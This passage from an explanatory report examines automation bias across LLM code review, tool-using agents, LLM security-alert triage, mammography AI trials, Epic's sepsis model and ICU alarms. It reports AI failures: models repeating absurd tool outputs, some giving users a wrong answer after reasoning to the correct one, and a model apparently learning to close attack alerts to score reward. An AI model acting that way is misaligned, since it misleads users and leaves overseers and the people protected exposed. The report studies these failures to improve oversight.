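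The 12-point gain is larger than the harm it was meant to repair. On the test functions, deepseek-chat had done only about six points worse with false assurances than with true notes. A likely explanation is that a refuted assurance, such as "the code contradicts the claim that this index is checked", shows the model where the vulnerability is. This would also explain why, in development, silently removing the refuted notes helped only about half as much as showing them. A real analyser whose assurances were mostly true would provide few such clues, so the gain in practice could be smaller.

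Separate verification doubles the number of calls and can lead a model to reject true warnings. When asked to check true notes, deepseek-chat rejected 45% of the warnings but only 2% of the assurances. A company could limit these errors by verifying only the assurances, which are also the notes that the models tend to accept unchecked.

### When following a wrong tool is reasonable

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, altered what 14 models received from a web search, another model's summary of a document, and a program that ran calculations. On questions that a model had answered correctly without the tool, the models gave the altered answer 56% of the time with search, 27% with summaries and 34% with calculations.

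Some of this trust in tools is sensible. Facts change, so a model should often prefer a search result to its memory, and a calculator is normally more reliable than a model that gets nine sums in ten right. The models' acceptance of absurd results is harder to defend. When a calculation was wrong by more than a factor of two, they still repeated the result about a quarter of the time. Some models wrote the correct answer in their reasoning and then gave the user the wrong one without a warning.

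Prompts that told the models to verify results reduced these errors for all three tools, unlike the instructions in *Trusting the Tool*. The difference may be due to the tasks, since a sum or a fact is a single claim, while the notes on a function can cover up to twelve operations.

Wang and Vemuri (2026) report an even more extreme case of deference in *When the Tool Decides*, in which a small language model sorted research papers into 40 subjects with help from a trained classifier. The model's answer matched the classifier's 97.6% to 99.2% of the time, although the classifier was right on only 30% to 71% of papers, depending on the group. Copying the classifier was still fairly reasonable, because the model was right on just 16% to 42% of papers without it. But the model failed to check further. The tool also offered a score meant to flag doubtful labels, yet in 83% of cases the model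 made a single call, took the label and stopped. Wang and Vemuri's prompt told the model to consult the tool, and they tested only models of up to seven billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones.

### Dangers outside the assigned task

A flag also draws the reviewer's attention to one finding, when something else in the same record may matter more. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, Shin (2026) tested whether a narrow task makes models leave out these other findings. He wrote 64 short radiology scenarios, each describing a lung nodule and an unrelated dangerous finding, such as air trapped under pressure around a lung. Four models read each scenario under each of three instructions.

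| Model | Asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule | Told to report only the nodule | Asked for all significant findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 0% | about 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 9% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48% | 0% | about 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53% | 0% | about 100% |

The percentages are the share of scenarios in which the model mentioned the dangerous finding. The zeros show only that models obey an order to leave things out. The results in the first column are more worrying, because the instruction there didn't forbid mentioning the other finding. The scenarios also described the danger in words, so the models didn't have to detect anything.

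Three larger models differed sharply on 24 of the scenarios. Claude Opus 4.8 mentioned the finding in 83% to 96% of cases under the two narrower instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro mentioned it in at most 9%. GPT-5 never mentioned it, although only nine of its answers to the work-up request were usable. Newer models have since replaced all three, and the differences between vendors make it hard to predict how the newer models would perform.

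The experiment contained no filter, so it didn't test automation bias. A real flag might narrow a model's attention more or less than Shin's instructions did. The experiment is still relevant to how the reviewer's task is worded, because a model asked "is this alert about the nodule correct?" may answer well without reporting anything else about the lung.

Shin also tried a remedy similar to separate verification, in which a second model read the same scenario and looked for anything critical that the first model's report had left out. The second model found all 24 omissions. It also raised an alert on three of 24 scenarios with no second danger, though it did not invent a second danger in any of them. At that rate, if one scan in 100 contained a second danger, the model would raise about 12 unnecessary alerts for each useful one.

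### Closing security alerts

Most of the alerts security teams receive are harmless, so a model that closes false alarms would be useful to them. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks are missed because of such a model. He simulated a large company's computer systems, with 73 attacks in the part of the run that he scored. A conventional filter produced alerts, and a language model decided which to close.

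| Review | Attacks that reach an analyst | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 39 of 73 | 32.7 |
| Filter, then Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 of 73 | 2.7 |
| Filter, then Gemini 4 | 27 of 73 | 3.3 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also dismissed every alert for 31% to 44% of the attacks the filter had caught. A manager who looked only at the number of closed alerts would not notice the missed attacks.

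Canale lost far fewer attacks when he limited what the model could decide. He improved the filter, sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and let the model close others only when it was highly confident. In three simulated runs, the improved filter caught 127 attacks, and only 25 of them could have been lost through Gemini 4's decisions. The model closed 109 alerts that showed signs of an attack, but none of the 25 attacks was lost, because each had set off another alert that stayed open. In three new runs, four attacks were lost.

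Training a model to close alerts can also make it close them too readily. Canale rewarded a small model with one point for closing a false alarm and half a point for passing an attack to an analyst. The model lost a point for closing an attack and gained nothing for passing on a false alarm. If an alert has probability p of being an attack, closing it scores 1 − 2p on average and passing it on scores 0.5p, so closing scores higher whenever p is below 40%. The bank in the earlier example, for which a miss cost 200 times as much as a false alarm, would want to pass on any alert with p above about 0.5%.

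Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about kinds of attack it had not seen. Afterwards, it closed 43% to 86% of them across six training runs. Canale suggests that the model learned the incentive, but he could not confirm this. A fivefold penalty for closing alerts about attacks gave mixed results.

A model may miss fewer attacks if it can search for more evidence. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 access to the logs behind 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of which belonged to the attack. They tried five common ways of organising the model's work, and it missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts. The simplest method, in which the model made a few searches and then decided, did best.

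The model seemed to treat empty log searches as evidence that an alert was harmless. Using a method that chose each search based on the last result, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when every search came back empty, compared with 30.3% when at least one returned a record. An empty result may mean only that the model searched for the wrong thing. However, the correlation does not show that empty searches caused the dismissals, since some alerts may be hard both to search for and to recognise.

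The model made more mistakes when it reviewed its own decision. In one method, it wrote questions about its draft answer, answered them and revised the draft, which fixed 25 mistakes and created 132. *Trusting the Tool* used a different verification step, in which a separate call compared specific claims with the code.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one model investigates and proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The reduction in misses seems more likely to come from how the new investigator gathered evidence than from the debate. The investigator's searches on attack alerts rarely came back empty, and on a subset of 300 alerts it caught 92.6% of attacks alone, the same as the full system. The judge overturned 31 decisions, each time clearing a harmless alert that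 the investigator had proposed escalating.

The test was also easier than it looks. Two rules about web-server errors had produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so a one-line instruction to escalate those errors would have missed only five attack alerts. The researchers had tuned their system on other alerts from the same scenario. Their second scenario, in which the system caught 19 of 20 attack alerts, is better evidence.

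Other results are more favourable to models. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised 96% of 50 real attacks in one set of alerts and four of five in another, with no false alarms. Half of the alerts in the first set were real attacks, which is far from normal working conditions, and five attacks are too few to measure a miss rate. *SIR-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that investigate security incidents, puts the share of real attacks that experienced human analysts recognise at about 85% to 90%. These figures come from different alerts, so they don't show whether people or models perform better.

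### How far the likeness to people goes

Liu and Gao compare their models to people with automation bias. The comparison works well for false assurances but poorly for false alarms. The students and pilots in the flight simulators usually acted on the software's false alarms, whereas the models usually checked the code first. Checking was easy for the models because the code was already in the prompt and they weren't also flying an aircraft.

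Participants in Parasuraman and colleagues' study caught the software's misses when they had no other task. The models also had only one task but still accepted false assurances, so competition between tasks can't be the cause. However, a long function with many notes may divide a model's attention in a similar way.

Alert fatigue could not appear in these experiments because the models reviewed each item with no memory of earlier ones. A deployed system might keep notes between alerts or learn from its past decisions, and after many false alarms it could become more likely to treat new alerts as false, much as an analyst does.

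A single model can make different mistakes on the same data, as two radiologists can on the same X-ray. Which attack alerts GPT-4.1 missed depended heavily on how Tsegai and colleagues organised its work. It missed 26 under all five of the common methods, but caught each of the other 199 under at least one. Escalating an alert whenever any of the five methods did would have cut the miss rate from 40% to 12%, but would also have sent 143 harmless alerts to analysts.

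## Trials and population studies of AI in breast screening

The experiments on mammogram readers used sets of X-rays in which the software was wrong far more often than it is in a clinic. To find out whether software leads to more missed cancers in ordinary use, researchers have to count the cancers that a whole screening programme misses. They can do this in breast screening because many missed cancers cause symptoms within a year or two and the diagnosis then appears in a cancer registry, whereas banks have no similar record of the money launderers they overlooked.

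### Interval cancers as a count of misses

An *interval cancer*, which counts as a missed event, is a cancer that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the woman's next scheduled screening or within two years of her last one.

Interval cancers can occur without a reading mistake. Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* explains that dense tissue can hide a tumour and that some tumours grow quickly between screenings. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports that only about 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram when researchers re-examined it.

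Counting interval cancers can also understate the number of misses. A slow-growing cancer that a reader overlooks may cause no symptoms before the next screening finds it, and then counts as a success. Longer follow-up finds more of these missed cancers. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography software, followed British women for 39 months, long enough to include their next three-yearly screening. The first reader's sensitivity was 44%. Two readers in Sweden reached 74%, with about two years of follow-up. The second reader accounts for some of that gap, but figures from studies with different follow-up periods are not comparable.

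These problems matter less when researchers randomly assign women to screening with or without AI. Hidden and fast-growing tumours should then be about equally common in both groups, so a large difference in interval cancers would probably come from how the mammograms were read.

### The first generation of detection software

Fenton and colleagues (2007), in *Influence of Computer-Aided Detection on Performance of Screening Mammography*, found that screening became less accurate in American clinics that adopted the older computer-aided detection (CAD) software. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no improvement in accuracy from CAD after American clinics had moved to digital mammography. Neither study randomised patients.

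*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD) of interval cancers*, a small experiment from 2003, suggests one reason. In it, 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With CAD, they picked out the cancer in 42% of readings of those 31 mammograms, up from 32% without it. But they also recalled healthy women in 24% of readings, up from 17%, and all 19 recalled more healthy women with CAD. In the Swedish trial described next, fewer than two women in a thousand had an interval cancer under ordinary screening. At that rate, the same changes would mean about 400 more needless recalls for each additional interval cancer caught.

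### One reader or two in the Swedish trial

The best evidence on newer software comes from MASAI, a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. In the AI group, software called Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

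The radiologists could see the software's score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists were supposed to read the mammogram themselves before turning the marks on. They also had instructions to recall women whose scores were in the top 1%, except for obvious false alarms.

In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist read every mammogram. The trial therefore tested whether software can replace the second reader for most women, and its results don't show what would happen if nobody read the low-scoring mammograms.

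Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report the screening results in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the follow-up results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| | AI-supported | Two readers, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
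| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*Specificity*, the share of women without cancer whom readers correctly did not recall, was the same in both groups. The AI group's higher sensitivity therefore did not come from recalling women more freely. Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading.

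The researchers decided in advance that AI-supported screening would pass if it led to at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. AI passed narrowly, but the trial did not establish that it reduces interval cancers. The Independent's *AI-supported breast cancer screenings result in fewer aggressive cases* reported the 12% as a benefit of AI, though a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the data are compatible with anything from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

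The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but most of it comes from the additional cancers found at screening. Sensitivity here means the cancers found at screening divided by those cancers plus the interval cancers, which turned up afterwards. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than the control group's screening, while the published rates imply only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group).

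Randomisation should have given the two groups about the same number of cancers to begin with, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Some of the gap may be due to chance. Some of the extra cancers may also have been ones that would never have caused symptoms, but this probably doesn't explain much of the gap, because 53 of the 76 were invasive and the AI group had no more of the least aggressive non-invasive kind. Much of the rest most likely arose because dozens of women in the control group still had an undiagnosed cancer. If the control group had as many cancers as the AI group, two radiologists without AI caught only about 63% of them.

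### Did a low score make readers careless?

A radiologist who opened a mammogram with a score of 2 knew that the software had rated it low risk and that nobody else would read it. The score might have made her search less carefully, or she might have taken more care because she was the only reader. MASAI compared two complete ways of screening, so it can't separate the effect of the score from the effects of the marks, the lack of a second reader and the instruction to recall the top 1%.

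The trial's results limit how much harm the whole arrangement could have done, and rough arithmetic shows why dropping the second reader was a small risk. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. In earlier studies of the same software, 87–90% of the cancers that screening detected had a score of 10, and mammograms with that score kept their second reader in the trial. Even if half of the extra cancers that a second reader finds had scored below 10, dropping that reader would have missed about 0.2 cancers per 1,000 women. The trial found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 in the AI group than in the control group.

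Low scores were much less reassuring about interval cancers. In the same earlier studies, only 45% of interval cancers had a score of 10. The rest scored lower, so in MASAI a single radiologist would have read those mammograms. Some of these cancers were probably invisible to any reader, but any misses caused by over-reliance would be among them.

Sixteen radiologists at one hospital unit read all the mammograms, and most had over five years of experience. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review written before the interval cancer results came out, pointed out that the evidence for higher detection came from one randomised trial, in one country, with one AI system.

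### The "normal" tag in Germany

PRAIM was a much larger study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites, but it was not randomised. Its 119 radiologists chose whether to use a viewer with AI for each mammogram (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*). Two radiologists read each mammogram, and the woman counted as part of the AI group if either used the AI viewer to submit a report.

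The software, from a company called Vara, tagged about 57% of mammograms as "normal". Radiologists saw this tag in their worklist before they opened the image, so it could influence their judgment from the start. The software also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of mammograms, which showed an alert only after a radiologist had judged one of them to be normal. The alert outlined the suspicious area, and the radiologist had to accept or reject it.

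Screening detected 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were about the same.

These figures are adjusted; the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0, a difference of only about 8%. Eisemann and colleagues learned during the study that some radiologists read all their "normal" mammograms in the AI viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The usual software could enlarge all four of a patient's images at once, which helps with suspicious cases, and the AI viewer at first could not. Annotations also didn't transfer well between programs, which made it awkward to discuss a case with colleagues who used a different one. The control group therefore got more of the suspicious mammograms, so a raw comparison would make the AI look worse than it was. MASAI avoided this problem by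 having the radiologists roll a die before each session to decide which group's mammograms they would read.

To correct for the switching, Eisemann and colleagues estimated how likely each mammogram was to be read with AI, based on which radiologists had read it and whether the software had tagged it as normal. They gave the most weight to mammograms that were about equally likely to be read with or without AI. They chose this method because it removed the bias in simulations, and several other analyses gave similar results. As a further check, they tested for an effect where none should exist and found 0.8%, but the margin of error ran from −10% to +12%. The correction is sensible, but it had to replace the original analysis plan, and the estimated size of the benefit depends on it. The authors' employers also include Vara.

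More than half of the additional cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts and may never do so. Detection of invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, but the increase was not statistically significant. PRAIM has no interval cancer results yet, so it does not show how many cancers radiologists missed.

### Cancers behind the tag

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on mammograms tagged "normal" and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor a safety-net result. They may have read the tagged mammograms faster because they trusted the tag, but mammograms that look normal to software probably also look normal to people and would be quick to read without a tag. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so it is unknown how much of the difference came from the tag.

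The cancers that radiologists found in tagged mammograms are more informative. The software scored every woman's mammogram, so the control group also had tagged mammograms, but radiologists did not see those tags in their reporting software.

| Mammograms tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Discussed at a consensus conference, per 100,000 | 5,186 | 5,089 |
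| Recalled, per 100,000 | 1,230 | 1,084 |
| Biopsied, per 100,000 | 53 | 80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 100,000 | 13 | 23 |

If radiologists in the AI group had found cancers at the control group's rate, they would have found 36 instead of 20. The missing 16 may be omission errors. The relative drop is close to that in Alberdi and colleagues' 2004 reading experiment, where recall of unmarked cancers fell from 46% to 21%.

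There are two reasons to doubt this explanation. First, with so few cancers, chance would produce a gap this wide roughly one time in 20. Second, readers who trusted the tag too much should have raised fewer suspicions, but the middle rows of the table show that the AI group sent just as many tagged mammograms to a consensus conference and recalled slightly more of the women. The groups diverged only at the biopsy. Hurried readers may still have noticed conspicuous but harmless lumps while overlooking faint signs of cancer, or the AI group's tagged mammograms may have contained fewer cancers in the first place.

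The switching that Eisemann and colleagues describe would not produce that second result by itself, because it depended on a mammogram's tag and every mammogram in the table has the same tag. But a woman's group depended on the software that her radiologists used to submit their reports. A radiologist who opened a "normal" mammogram, saw something worrying and switched to the program with the better zoom could have put a woman with cancer into the control group. Eisemann and colleagues don't report this happening, but the same reasons for switching would apply. The results in the table are also not adjusted for which radiologists read which mammograms.

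The figures are therefore consistent with radiologists relying on the tag but don't show that they do. A screening programme could settle the question fairly cheaply by hiding the tag on a random share of the mammograms that receive it and comparing how many cancers radiologists find with and without it.

### Alerts that readers accepted and rejected

The safety net appeared 2,233 times. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the alerts, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed. That may be slightly overstated, since each woman had another reader who might have caught some of the cancers.

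Radiologists rejected the other 1,156 alerts. Nobody yet knows how many of those alerts correctly flagged cancer, but two to three years of follow-up should show this.

The British GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening in multiple workflow settings*, illustrates how the alert threshold affects reviewers' work. Software picked out 1,345 cases for an extra human review, and the reviewers recalled 55 women and found 11 cancers. That is one cancer for every 122 alerts, compared with one for every 11 in PRAIM. The reviewers dismissed over half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms, and the extra reviews usually took no longer than an ordinary reading.

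The GEMINI researchers take the quick dismissals as a sign that senior readers could assess the AI's opinion critically. That is plausible, but a tired reader who had stopped expecting to find anything would also be quick. The researchers calculated that a stricter threshold would have produced 896 alerts and still caught 10 of the 11 cancers. The looser threshold therefore required 449 more reviews to find one more cancer, not counting any effect the extra alerts may have had on how carefully people read the rest.

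### How screening can improve while the bias remains

PRAIM shows how software can mislead readers and still help a screening programme. On the most pessimistic interpretation, the tag led readers to miss 16 cancers, while the safety net found 204. Even if another reader would have caught half of those 204, the net gain would still be 86 cancers detected.

Wrong all-clears also seem to have been much rarer in PRAIM than in the reading experiments. Only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that radiologists found, or 1.6%, were in mammograms tagged as normal. The software's true miss rate must be higher, because that figure leaves out cancers that both it and the radiologists missed. A normal tag that almost halved detection would barely change the number of cancers a programme finds if so few cancers were tagged that way.

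The trials also compare AI with unaided radiologists, who miss many cancers, so correct flags have many chances to help. In both studies, radiologists saw some of the software's advice only after forming an opinion. Eisemann and colleagues think this delay limits automation bias, but neither study tested its effect separately.

A good overall result is therefore weak evidence that readers resist the software's mistakes. The same readers might do badly with software that missed more cancers, or at a clinic where the software's performance had slipped without anyone noticing. Even if results improve on average, the few women whose cancers the software rated as normal may have been better off without it.

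### When nobody reads the low-risk mammograms

If the software rarely tags a cancer as normal, a clinic might save time by not reading the mammograms it tags as normal. Eisemann and colleagues simulated this with the PRAIM data. In the simulation, detection was 16.7% higher than in the control group, close to the 17.6% when radiologists read every mammogram. Recalls fell by 15%, and radiologists had 57% fewer mammograms to read.

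The loss is small because the AI group loses only the 20 cancers that its radiologists found in tagged mammograms. If the tag had led them to overlook another 16, those were already missing from the group's total before the simulation. The drop from 17.6% to 16.7% may therefore understate how useful it would be for people to read these mammograms without seeing the tag. At the control group's rate, a clinic would miss one cancer that radiologists could have found for about every 4,300 mammograms it left unread, a much lower rate than at either threshold that Bernstein and colleagues tried with different software and different women.

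A Spanish trial called AITIC tested AI triage on 31,301 women. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis for Breast Cancer Screening* summarises the 2026 paper. The AI system Transpara scored each examination. Under the AI strategy, the 19,917 examinations (64%) that scored 1 to 7 counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Separately, two radiologists without AI read every examination in the usual way, so the researchers could compare both strategies on the same women.

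The AI strategy found 228 cancers and the usual one found 198. Of these, 54 were found only by the AI strategy and 24 only by the usual one. The software had cleared 11 of those 24 without a reader. The other 13 were in examinations that two radiologists had read with AI support and judged normal, so the AI strategy missed slightly more of these cancers in examinations that radiologists read than in those left unread.

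The trial also provides some evidence on how many additional cancers radiologists might find once software has removed the easy cases, a number Bernstein and colleagues had to guess. Radiologists in the AI strategy found 41 more cancers among the examinations they read, far more than the 11 lost. However, they had the software's marks to help them, so the trial can't show whether having fewer examinations to read would alone have made them more alert.

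Nine of the 11 cancers were in examinations that used tomosynthesis, a form of mammography that takes images from several angles. The reported workload figures imply that the software cleared about one detectable cancer per 1,000 unread tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 unread ordinary mammograms. The counts are small, and tomosynthesis may have let the comparison readers spot subtler cancers. But the AI strategy found no more cancers overall in the tomosynthesis group, so a clinic using tomosynthesis might save time without finding more cancers.

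Recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. Allegretto reports in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this met the trial's standard for being no worse than usual care, while OncoDaily reports that it did not. If the standard allowed a relative increase of at most 5%, as OncoDaily says, then OncoDaily is right, because recalls rose by almost 15%.

AITIC couldn't measure how many interval cancers the AI strategy would leave if a clinic used it alone, because every woman had both kinds of reading. The radiologists in the usual strategy found the 11 cancers that the software had cleared, so those women were diagnosed. In a clinic that had adopted the AI strategy, no radiologist would have read those mammograms, and the cancers would have surfaced later or at the next screening. To measure interval cancers under the AI strategy, researchers would have to randomise women,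 as MASAI did, and leave one group's low-scoring mammograms unread.

EDITH, the largest trial under way, plans to enrol 700,000 women at 30 sites in the UK to test whether software can replace the second reader, according to Yesil (2026) in *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*. A person would still read each mammogram. In the meta-analysis *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, Roy, Sossavi and Molière warn that replacing a reader may just move work to the people who settle disagreements, whereas sorting mammograms by risk has consistently cut radiologists' work by about half.

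The threshold also matters much more if nobody reads the mammograms that the software rates low-risk. When researchers ran Google's software at 12 British sites without letting it affect anyone's care, the data differed from those in their earlier tests, and they had to recalibrate the threshold. A person who reads every mammogram has a chance to catch cancers that a badly set threshold puts in the low-risk group. Without that check, the first sign of a bad threshold could be a rise in interval cancers a year or two later.

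## Operating records from hospitals, a child-protection hotline and AI agents

Most organisations have no equivalent of a cancer registry, only operating records of what the software flagged and what staff did about it. These records cover far more decisions than any experiment, and the staff were making decisions about real patients or families. But the records seldom show what happened to items the software did not flag, or what staff would have done without the software.

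### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 the health-record software company Epic released a model that scores patients' risk of sepsis so that staff can act sooner. Hundreds of US hospitals were using the model when *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis.

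The paper's abstract reports an *area under the curve* of 0.63 for the model. This is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing would produce 0.5. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports that Epic's own tests at three sites had found values between 0.76 and 0.83. The review pooled three independent studies and found a value of 0.65.

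*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports that past research on admitted patients found a sensitivity of 33% and a positive predictive value of 12%. If 7% of stays involve sepsis, the model flagged about 19% of stays. Flagging the same number at random would have caught about 19% of sepsis cases. The model did better than chance, but it missed two-thirds of cases and raised about seven false alarms for every correct flag.

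Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported Epic's reply that a higher threshold, with fewer false alarms, would suit doctors and nurses. A higher threshold could only have lowered the sensitivity further. The two sides also disagreed about what counts as sepsis. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* quotes a researcher who accepted Epic's analysis but thought the company's definition of sepsis, which was based on billing codes, was too imprecise to be useful to hospitals or patients.

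### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four US health systems, each of which had first retrained the model on its own patients. To compare the sites, the researchers set each site's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

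| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Area under the curve | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, per visit | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Flags to check per case within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

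Version 2 raised fewer false alarms than version 1 at the same sensitivity, about three to seven for each correct flag compared with six to 13. But Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, while 95 organisations with a total of 731 hospitals were using version 2.

The score threshold needed to catch 60% of cases varied widely between sites. It was 37 at Emory and 14 at Michigan. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, and its staff might not have noticed.

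The 60% figure excludes some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded anyone who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour without one. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If those cases count as misses, the model caught about 42% of all sepsis cases there. The excluded cases had no usable score, like the invented bank's unscreened transfers, although staff may already have been caring for patients who arrived so ill.

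The positive predictive value in the table counts each visit once, but the model updates its scores every 15 minutes and can flag the same patient many times. A much smaller share of individual flags is useful. At Michigan, staff who checked every flag would check 35 for each one followed by sepsis within 12 hours. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found a similar gap, with a positive predictive value of 14.5% per hospital stay but about 4% per score, or 24 false alerts for each true one. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces interruptions but doesn't make the alerts more accurate.

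### Missed sepsis and missing comparisons

In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if the patient showed signs of organ failure and staff had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics. If the software and the staff both missed a case and the patient never got that treatment, the study counted the patient as free of sepsis. The model's true sensitivity is therefore probably lower than the study measured.

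An alert can also prompt treatment that causes the alert to be counted as correct. If a doctor sees an alert for a patient with failing kidneys and orders a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, the patient then meets the definition of sepsis, even if something else caused the kidney failure. The researchers looked for this effect and found that sepsis was no more common after version 2 arrived than before. However, version 1 had already been sending alerts at all four sites, so this check can't show how sepsis rates would compare with those in a hospital without alerts.

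We also can't tell from the records how many cases the staff would have missed without help. Among the cases that the model flagged before staff had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when sepsis is suspected), its median lead over the staff ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours. The alert may have prompted the order, or the doctor may have been about to place it anyway. A hospital could find out by recording the model's scores for a few months without showing them to anyone. The researchers said that such silent testing of both versions would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

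### Alarms in intensive care

Bedside monitors in intensive care sound an alarm when a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure or breathing looks abnormal. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded all 2,558,760 alarms from 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

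Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms of six kinds and judged 88.8% of them false. One patient, whose weak electrical signal the monitor misread, produced 45% of these alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

| Alarm | Number reviewed | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole (no heartbeat) | 792 | 67% |
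| Ventricular tachycardia | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia | 1,260 | 97% |

The overall rate combines alarms that differed widely in accuracy. Ventricular fibrillation stops the heart from pumping blood, and about two-thirds of the alarms for it were correct. A nurse who knew this could reasonably run to a fibrillation alarm but finish her current task before checking one for accelerated ventricular rhythm, which under treatment guidelines should be left alone even when it is real. If she had stopped listening to alarms altogether, she would miss both.

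Many correct alarms were also useless. There were 168 real episodes of ventricular tachycardia, excluding those of one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 12 lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening. Another patient had a known irregular rhythm and a heart rate just above the monitor's default limit. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

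Drew and colleagues measured the alarm burden on staff, but not how staff responded. They also didn't look for dangerous rhythms that set off no alarm, so their data can't be used to calculate the monitors' sensitivity. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that people generally expect more alarms to cause more fatigue, but that nobody has established how strong the link is and researchers don't agree on how to measure fatigue. In *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a review of newer monitors, 30 of 48 studies of alerting reported mainly negative effects. The worst was that staff ignored alarms, including some that could have meant a patient was deteriorating.

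### Repeated reminders in primary care

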